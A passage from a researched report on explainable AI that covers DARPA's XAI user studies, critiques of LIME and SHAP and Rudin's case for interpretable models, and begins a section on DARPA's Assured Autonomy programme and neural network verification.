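| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All three groups | 69.3% | 64.3% |

Ray and colleagues reported an overall gain of eight percentage points because they compared the games with explanations against everyone's opening games, including those of the group that never saw explanations. Comparing the same workers with and without explanations, as the table does, gives a gain of five points. That estimate is less certain than it would be with 1,469 independent games, because the same people played multiple games. Heat maps alone had no statistically significant effect.

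The explanations helped most when the network was performing badly. In games where most of its answers were wrong, players did significantly better if they had seen at least one reasonably accurate explanation. In one example, the related answers showed that the network had detected a toilet in two of the photographs, probably because it had mistaken a bath or a basin for one. The player held back from the obvious choice, asked about a sink, and found the right picture. But inaccurate explanations harmed players' performance, and Ray and colleagues suggest that they led players to reject correct answers.

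In an earlier version of the game, about 60 people competed in teams for cash and could give up two points per question to see explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they did so and 28% of the rest. This comparison is weak, since keener players may have chosen explanations more often. The change in use over time is more informative, rising from 61% of games in the first half of the experiment to 91% in the second, even though using explanations took points and time. Players evidently wanted explanations, which is a finding about satisfaction rather than performance.

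### Better understanding, slower decisions

At Oregon State, the explanations concerned an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game. For each possible move, such an agent normally computes a single number, the total reward it expects from then on. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built an agent that breaks this number down by type of reward:

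*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is a move, and each *Q*_c is the expected reward of one type, such as points for damaging enemy forts. Suppose that attacking on the left has an expected gain of 120 points for damage to the enemy and an expected loss of 50 for damage to friendly forts, while attacking on the right has an expected gain of 60 and an expected loss of 10. The agent attacks on the left because the total there is 70 points, compared with 50 on the right. A bar chart of the four numbers shows that the agent chose the move with more expected damage to friendly forts because it also had more expected damage to the enemy.

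The agent chooses its move by adding up the numbers shown in these "reward bars", so they are not a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense. But they make only this last step readable, because a separate neural network produces each number.

The researchers recruited 124 people who had never studied AI, most of whom had some experience of strategy games. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers graded.

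People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments if the explanations made no difference). The published statistics imply that the explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores between these two groups. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect, while the effect of saliency maps fell just short of significance.

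Eight participants, none of them trained in AI, also found a flaw in the agent that a developer would want to know about. All eight had seen the reward bars. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes moved at random, and some of those moves were attacks on its own side. Its predictions still allowed for such attacks after the random moves had stopped.

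Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and the control group best. At one of these three, the agent attacked the enemy in the poorest health. A control participant could guess this by a simple rule, but people with more information tried to use all of it and so rejected the right answer. At several other decisions, the agent's choice was so counterintuitive that no group did better than random guessing.

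The extra information also took time to absorb. Seeing both bars and maps slowed each decision by more than the sum of the delays each caused alone. People shown both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that people tend to assume others share their beliefs. A person who sees a photograph of a barn will expect an image classifier to call it a barn. If the classifier has labelled it "flagpole", an explanation has to overcome that expectation.

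The Rutgers team treated this as a teaching problem. A teacher choosing examples for a pupil needs some idea of what the pupil will conclude from them. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for the pupil, a modified version of the classifier that could learn from a few examples. They gave it different sets of four training pictures, two of barns and two of flagpoles, and calculated how likely each set was to lead it to the classifier's answer. The rule for choosing a set is

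*P*(set | label, image) ∝ *f*(label | image, set)

where *f* is the stand-in's probability of giving the classifier's label to the image after learning from that set. A set that makes the classifier's answer twice as likely is twice as likely to be chosen. The same rule can select pixels instead of whole pictures, and it then produces a saliency map mathematically equivalent to RISE, the Boston University method that hides parts of an image and watches the score. The experiment therefore tested RISE on people as well.

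The 631 participants each saw about 150 photographs and, for each one, chose which of two labels the classifier had given it. The researchers deliberately made the classifier wrong on two photographs out of three, so someone who always assumed it was right would score only 33%, and someone who tossed a coin would score 50%. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw both maps and well-chosen examples.

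| Correct predictions of the classifier's label | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations helped people catch errors but also made them doubt some correct answers. The overall gain depends on the unusually high number of errors in the test. If the percentages in the first two rows stayed the same for a classifier that erred on one photograph in ten, explanations would reduce correct predictions from 80% to about 75%. They would make no overall difference at an error rate of about 36%. These estimates are rough because people would probably adjust to a more reliable classifier, but they show how easily a gain in the laboratory can become a loss in the workplace. An analyst might still accept fewer correct predictions overall if missing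 an error were far worse than checking a correct answer.

Maps made people more sceptical of the classifier, which helped them predict its mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Well-chosen examples helped people predict its correct answers, particularly for unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of terrier, but did not significantly help them predict its mistakes. The examples had to be chosen carefully, because examples as a whole made no significant difference compared with showing none.

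Although these three experiments provide a good deal of evidence about explanations, they provide almost none about whether readable models can match black boxes, because none compared the explained system with a separate, stronger one that gave no explanations. In the SRI and Rutgers studies, researchers added explanations to an existing kind of deep network, so the control group could use the same model. At Oregon State, the researchers built both the agent and the game, and nobody measured whether splitting up the rewards had reduced the agent's skill.

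### The organisers' verdict

The 2021 retrospective is the programme's fullest self-assessment, and all four people who wrote it had a stake in how the programme was judged. Gunning created the programme and managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. Eric Vorm led the evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory, and Yunyan Wang advised DARPA as a technical contractor. The journal accepted the article three weeks after submission, following one round of minor revisions.

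Gunning and colleagues report that the programme planned shared test problems for its second phase but never based the evaluation on them. They justify the change by saying that trying many approaches on many problems seemed more valuable, but it also left the programme without a ranking of its methods. In the final year, Vorm's team instead introduced an "explanation scoring system", which graded the design of each user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This was a useful check on the quality of the research, but a well-designed study could get a high grade even if the explanation it tested was useless.

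About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants took part unsupervised, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Online participants are a reasonable choice for testing whether someone can guess a photograph, but a poor substitute for an intelligence analyst who knows her subject, uses the same system every day and takes the blame for its mistakes.

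The organisers had become more optimistic about the assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They reported evidence that making a system explainable can improve its performance. They reasoned that training a network to give explanations as well as answers provides additional guidance about what to learn. For example, a network that has to point to the lorry as well as name it cannot rely so easily on the dust. Gunning and colleagues added that this might not hold in every case and that much work remained to find out when it does. The argument concerns deep networks that learn to explain themselves, so it does not settle whether a model with a readable structure can perform as well as one without.

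They counted one clear failure, which was the attempt to model explanation computationally. DARPA had asked the psychologists to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the teams' results, but this proved "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead produced descriptive models, which the evaluators used to plan their studies. Without a computational model, nobody could calculate in advance whether an explanation would help a given person, so each new explanation still had to be tested in an experiment. The Rutgers stand-in was a small step towards such a model, but it predicted people's success only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

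The organisers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. They compared the problem to a doctor explaining one diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and judged that AI systems were a long way from adapting their explanations like this automatically. Oregon State's results suggest that even one user may need different help from one decision to the next.

They thought one of the more intriguing results came from Berkeley, where users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. They also expected such systems to be essential for close collaboration between people and AI. But greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

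### The toolkit and its new users

DARPA had planned from early on for the programme to leave behind a software library. Kitware, a software company in New York state that had been part of Berkeley's team, built the first version of this library, the Explainable AI Toolkit, with a further year of funding (Kitware, 2023). According to the project's website, XAITK, the toolkit combines a searchable collection of the teams' separate contributions with a common software framework.

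The part of the toolkit that attracted the Pentagon's interest was a package for making saliency maps, which *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) introduced to other researchers. Kitware had focused on the package in talks with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center about adding explanations to the centre's testing. The toolkit later became part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that develops common software for testing AI. The Pentagon's slides *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) list it among testing tools and describe it as a way to generate saliency maps for a model's predictions.

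In December 2023 Kitware announced a $1.7 million defence contract for AI testing software, mostly to simulate how changes in a camera would affect a model. A $2.2 million contract followed in November 2024. Kitware (2024) said it would pay for more work on the explanation toolkit and a companion toolkit that tests how well models cope with altered images. Both contracts are small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that DARPA spent on the original research.

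This confirms that software from the programme entered the Pentagon's testing tools, a more modest achievement than use in the field. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) names no military unit or operational system that used the toolkit, and describes moving it into "more operational environments" as future work. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says JATIC serves its own programmes, research laboratories, companies and universities.

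The toolkit's users also differ from the ones Gunning had in mind, because JATIC's software is for people who test models before anyone depends on them. These testers often have no access to a model's internals, so xaitk-saliency prioritizes methods that treat the model as a black box. Kitware has been exploring how to combine its two toolkits, so that a tester could alter an image until a model fails and then use a saliency map to investigate the failure. The tester would already know that the model was wrong, and the map could only show where in the picture to look for the cause.

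## Outside tests of post-hoc explanation, 2018 to 2026

DARPA's teams mostly tested whether explanations helped people, while researchers elsewhere also tested whether such explanations were true of the models they described. Much of that work concerns LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for feature attribution, which means explaining a single prediction by giving each feature of the input (a word, a patch of a photograph, an applicant's income) a number for its importance.

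### Where LIME and SHAP came from

LIME and SHAP both came from the University of Washington, and DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded neither. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), more than a year before the programme's teams started work. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a centre within a semiconductor research programme that DARPA co-sponsored, so some DARPA money may have reached LIME that way. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the same month the teams started. They acknowledged the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society, but not DARPA.

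To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of a picture, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original, and keeps only a handful of features. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

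*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the black box, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered copies, π gives the nearer copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result is an estimate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated that fitting it introduces uncertainty of its own, which users should not overlook.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee illustrate it with a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, SHAP adds the symptoms one at a time in every possible order. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and the cough then subtracts 3. In the other order, the cough adds 5 and the fever subtracts 3. Each symptom's average contribution is therefore +1, and the two add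 up to the score of 2. For a model with *M* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so the general-purpose version of SHAP samples them and runs the same kind of regression as LIME, with different weights.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. They also asked people to divide the credit for the sickness score, and SHAP's values matched their answers much more closely than the alternatives did. But an explanation that matches intuition can still mislead. SHAP gives the fever +1, which suggests that the fever raises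 the score, yet curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map looks the same after a network's learned numbers are replaced with random ones, the map cannot be describing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test randomised a trained network's layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and redrew the map after each step until nothing the network had learned was left. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs. The other test shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

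The simplest method, the gradient, passed both tests. It measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers, also passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when every layer was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. An analyst who saw a neatly outlined lorry could easily take the outline as evidence that the network had based its score on the lorry.

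Integrated Gradients gave a less clear result. It multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values, which show whether a region counted for or against the label, had become meaningless. They concluded that looking at maps, which the field had often relied on, is a poor way to choose between methods.

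The tests did not include LIME, SHAP or RISE. These methods work from the model's outputs, so they are unlikely to ignore the model altogether, though they can describe it inaccurately. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also disputes the tests, reporting that their results depend on the pictures used. When the researchers composed images from two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A picture with one prominent object is a weak test, since a good map and an edge detector will both pick it out. So the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found do not show that a method is unsuitable for every task. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check, applying it to a new image classifier whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised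 its weights.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both question the model about altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real cases. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and must let a regulator query it. They built a wrapper that behaves as follows:

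*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. An ordinary random forest, trained on examples of both real and altered cases, tells them apart. Real people get the biased classifier's decisions, while the explanation tool mostly receives the harmless one's.

They tried this on three sets of records. One came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. In each case *f* used only race or gender, and ψ used a single decoy feature. The last two columns give the share of unseen cases in which the wrapper moved the explanation's emphasis away from race or gender.

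| Records | Biased classifier used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one Florida defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0.0 after it, with the whole 0.42 shifting to the decoy. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. With two decoys instead of one, it displaced race from first place in only 67% of the Florida cases and 71% of the communities, because SHAP's values must add up to a fixed total and some of that total was still assigned to race.

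The wrapper built against LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every unseen case, but the one built against SHAP matched it on only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities. Some of the bias that SHAP failed to report was therefore no longer in the wrapper. Even so, an explanation should reveal the bias of a classifier that decides by race in at least three-quarters of cases.

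A regulator could catch this fraud without LIME or SHAP by comparing the wrapper's decisions across racial groups on real records. This would expose the bias because the wrapper is useful to the company only if it treats real people in the biased way. The more general problem, which also affects honest developers, is that both tools explain a decision partly by how the model treats cases that never occur. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is one recent attempt.

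### What a SHAP value leaves open

Suppose a model that uses only income gives the loan applicant from the earlier example, who earns £30,000, a 70% chance of approval. SHAP compares her with a typical applicant, who earns £20,000 and has a 50% chance, and attributes the 20-point difference to her income. She would naturally conclude that earning more would help.

A SHAP value might not show whether a model's score is rising or falling at the applicant's position. Suppose two models both give 50% at £20,000 and 70% at £30,000. The first could rise steadily between those points and keep rising, while the second could peak at 80% at £25,000 and be falling by £30,000. SHAP gives +20 in both cases, because with one feature the value is the difference between the two applicants' scores.

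In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. *Linearity* means that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often recommend them for that reason.

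The theorem says that if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution there is a model with both. The proof constructs one by leaving the model alone near the applicant and bending it further away until the total comes out as required. Let *a* be the chance that the applicant correctly recognises a model in which more income helps, and *b* the chance that she correctly recognises one in which it hurts, each taken for the worst such model. If she has only the attribution to go on, then

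*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1. The same limit applies when a doctor wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

A worst-case theorem may not tell us much about the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular problems but failed on others, and no method beat guessing by much on images.

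The result for images is harsher than it sounds because each "feature" was a single pixel, whereas an analyst would ask about a region such as the lorry or the dust. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for asking about groups of features. It gives an impossibility proof that applies even to very simple functions if their features are correlated, and a positive result for attributions to groups.

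Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. The applicant, for example, can have the bank rerun her application at £31,000. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculated that roughly 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That takes little compute for a small model, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and each set of queries answers only one question.

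### Whether explanations improve decisions

To be useful, even a true explanation has to change what people do. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with the studies that had reported better decisions when an AI system gave explanations. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and together they score somewhere in between. An explanation that leads the person to accept all the AI's answers will raise the team's score to 90%. This will look like a success, although the person has contributed nothing. An intelligence agency or a hospital should want a team that scores higher than either member alone, because each catches some of the other's mistakes.

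Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants and tested it on three datasets. Some participants saw only its recommendations, and others also saw explanations. Teams of a person and the AI performed better than either alone, but the explanations added nothing to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which is close to the opposite of the appropriate trust Gunning had asked for.

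This seems to conflict with the Rutgers experiment, in which saliency maps made people more sceptical, but the tasks differed. The Rutgers classifier was usually wrong, often about something participants could see for themselves. Bansal's participants had to find the right answer with the help of advice that was usually worth following, and an explanation attached to a plausible answer reads as an argument for it. The SRI guessing game fits this pattern too. Explanations may help people catch mistakes they already know enough to recognise, and do little or even cause harm when they don't. That is a guess from a few experiments with different designs, but it would also explain the mixed results within DARPA's programme.

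### Rudin's argument for doing without explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more radical conclusion from the failures of post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models instead of black-box ones. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the essay in 2019.

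Her case rests partly on logic. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same as the black box, and if people could understand it, they would not need the original. Any useful explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that one explanation in ten is wrong can't tell whether this is the one. The argument is sound for explanations of a whole model but weaker against LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted that complete faithfulness is usually impossible and asked only for faithfulness near the single case being explained, where a simple account of the model might be accurate enough.

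An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without computing them the way the model does. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias after fitting a simple model to its scores and finding that race helped predict them. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Slack and colleagues' wrapper concealed a bias, whereas ProPublica's model may have attributed one to the wrong cause. An outsider could not have settled either case from the explanation.

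Her most contested claim is that making a model interpretable often doesn't reduce its accuracy. She reprints DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability, calling it "a fictional depiction", and questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She writes that when the features are already meaningful and the data are properly prepared, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the records.

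Her main example is a replacement for COMPAS. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules and found this one:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
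4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the short list uses three. Rudin reports that they have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

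CORELS chooses its rules by minimising the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

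The example is limited evidence about deep learning because COMPAS, by Rudin's account, is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and it would probably be interpretable if the company didn't keep it secret. Matching its accuracy shows that a court gains no accuracy by buying a secret questionnaire. For her wider claim, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate.

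She proposed two rules for governments. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since it would replace DARPA's sketch with measurements for individual applications.

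### Two replies

Some tasks may have no competitive interpretable model. Ribeiro and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2016, arguing that a scorecard of five to ten features may suit medicine but is useless for classifying text, where the evidence is spread over thousands of words. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that some high-stakes task may need a black box. She had not met such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. DARPA's analyst, who works with video and photographs, is outside those fields, so both sides could be right about the problems they had in mind.

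The other reply is that an imperfect explanation can still help someone find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

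A test on text had a more practical result. A classifier that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, because it had learned to rely on email headers and the names of frequent posters. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the web pages. Most online workers who saw explanations of both classifiers correctly picked the second, despite its lower score on the standard test and their lack of training in machine learning. Other workers improved the first classifier by striking out words that looked irrelevant, in three rounds that took each person under four minutes.

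Even Rudin allows for this use. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in images from one type of machine, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. A misleading explanation does a developer little harm, because she can test it by deleting the word or moving the husky onto grass and running the model again, but a judge who has only a risk score and its explanation cannot check either before deciding on bail.

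## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme from 2017: proving properties of small neural networks

DARPA announced its second programme, Assured Autonomy, on 16 August 2017, three months after the Explainable AI teams had started work. It paid researchers to produce evidence of what a network will do in situations that nobody has tried, including mathematical proofs about neural networks. An engineer who has to certify a self-steering aircraft needs this evidence as well as post-hoc explanations, which describe outputs the network has already produced. One aim, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), was to let unmanned aircraft fly in the same controlled airspace as passenger planes.

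### Goals, teams and money

The programme aimed for continual assurance, which begins at design time and continues while the machine is in use. In DARPA's briefing to bidders, programme manager Sandeep Neema used figures from a RAND Corporation report to show what testing alone would require: 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

His plan relied on "conditional evidence", a proof or test result that holds only while some assumption holds. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers might prove that it stays on the taxiway as long as the network's estimate of its position is never more than a metre out. Software on the aircraft would then watch for signs that the assumption had failed. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

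- *Design for assurance* covered tools for modelling, verifying and testing a machine before anyone uses it.
- *Assurance monitoring and control* covered learning methods that respect safety limits, and software that enforces those limits or detects when conditions no longer resemble the training data.
- *Dynamic assurance* meant turning the assurance case, the tree of claims and evidence, into something a computer could re-evaluate while the machine was running.
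- *Integration and experimentation platforms* supplied vehicles and test problems for everyone else. DARPA expected to choose two, to show that the tools did not depend on one type of vehicle, and it barred the suppliers from working in the other three areas.

The schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022, with a first phase of 18 months and two more of 15 months each. Neema also gave bidders targets, which he labelled illustrative.

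| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities needed to describe a verifiable system | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components in it | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitors | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

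These numbers were based on the example of an unmanned ship that had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea while trailing a vessel that was trying to escape. The starting point was zero learned components, which means DARPA thought existing proof methods could not yet handle a vehicle with even one neural network.

The winning bidders were mostly teams of companies and universities. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on proofs about learned components and on assurance cases that a machine can check. Galois, which had designed the Ivory language for HACMS, led a group from Purdue, Oregon State, Rice and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a plan to build proof into training, so that a network would be provably correct once trained. The company also planned to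 generate test cases from a symbolic model of the network and its surroundings. SRI developed TrinityAI, a set of methods addressing trustworthiness, interpretability and resistance to attack.

DARPA has not published a total cost in one place, but its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. These add up to about $59 million, or $33 million without the request. The final total was probably higher, since the schedule had two more years to run. For each of the three years, DARPA listed slightly less for Assured Autonomy than for Explainable AI. Individual contracts could be small; SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists SRI's share as $2.02 million.

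### Why proof is hard even for simple units

Most networks in this research use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Between the ReLUs, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. Each step is easy to analyse alone, but the network as a whole is hard to analyse because the steps can combine in so many ways.

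Two units are enough to see the problem. Take the network

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

and suppose that *x* can be anything from −1 to 2, and that safety requires the output to stay between 0 and 1.

Interval bounds, the method of proof that needs the least computation, gives the lowest and highest possible value at each step. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 lies between −2 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range contains every actual output, but it is too wide to prove the property because interval bounds treat the two units as independent. An output of 2 would need the first unit to give 2 while the second gives 0, but the first gives 2 only when *x* = 2, where the second gives 1.

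The exact method splits the problem into cases by whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. Within each case every ReLU is linear, so only simple algebra remains.

| Input to first unit, *x* | Input to second unit, *x* − 1 | Values of *x* covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | −1 to 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 0 to 1 | *x* − 0 = *x* |
| Positive | Positive | 1 to 2 | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 |
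| Negative | Positive | None | Impossible |

The output is 0, then rises to 1 and stays there. Its true range is therefore 0 to 1, so the property holds for every *x*, including values nobody tested.

Two units gave four combinations of signs, and each further unit doubles the number. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, 30 have more than a billion, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations are impossible, such as the one in the last row of the table, but a program has to do some work to rule them out.

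Probably no shortcut for verifying neural networks works on all of them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a collection of test networks built from logic puzzles called 3-SAT. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "*A* or *B* or not *C*". Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester converted 100 such puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, and another rejects any input that is neither 0 nor 1. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with 700 hidden units. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Networks trained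 for practical purposes may be easier to verify, so researchers look for shortcuts that usually work.

### Marabou, NNV and Verisig

Three of the best-known tools from these years were Marabou from Stanford, NNV from Vanderbilt University and Verisig from the University of Pennsylvania. Stanford's part in the programme is clear from the Collins team's own summary, in which the team promised new methods for formally verifying learned components, the kind of work Marabou is used for. Groups at Vanderbilt and Penn also took part, so DARPA very probably paid for some of the work on NNV and Verisig as well. DARPA did not pay for the whole line of research, because all three tools extended existing methods.

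*Marabou* saves time by delaying the splitting. To prove that *f* never reaches 1.2, it searches for an input at which *f* does reach 1.2. In outline, it starts by replacing each ReLU with looser conditions that involve only straight lines, which a computer can solve quickly. For example, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line that goes from 0 at *x* = −1 to 2 at *x* = 2. These looser conditions allow the first unit to give 1.33 at *x* = 1 while the second gives 0, so the output appears able to reach 1.33. The first unit cannot actually give 1.33 there, because ReLU(1) is 1.

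Marabou can then split on the unit that caused the false alarm. If *x* is negative, both units give 0, so *f* is 0. If *x* is positive, the first unit gives exactly *x* and the second gives at least *x* − 1, so *f* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output cannot reach 1.2 in either case, so the proof is complete after one split, without checking all four combinations. This saves little work here, but with hundreds of units it can make the difference between a proof that finishes and one that doesn't.

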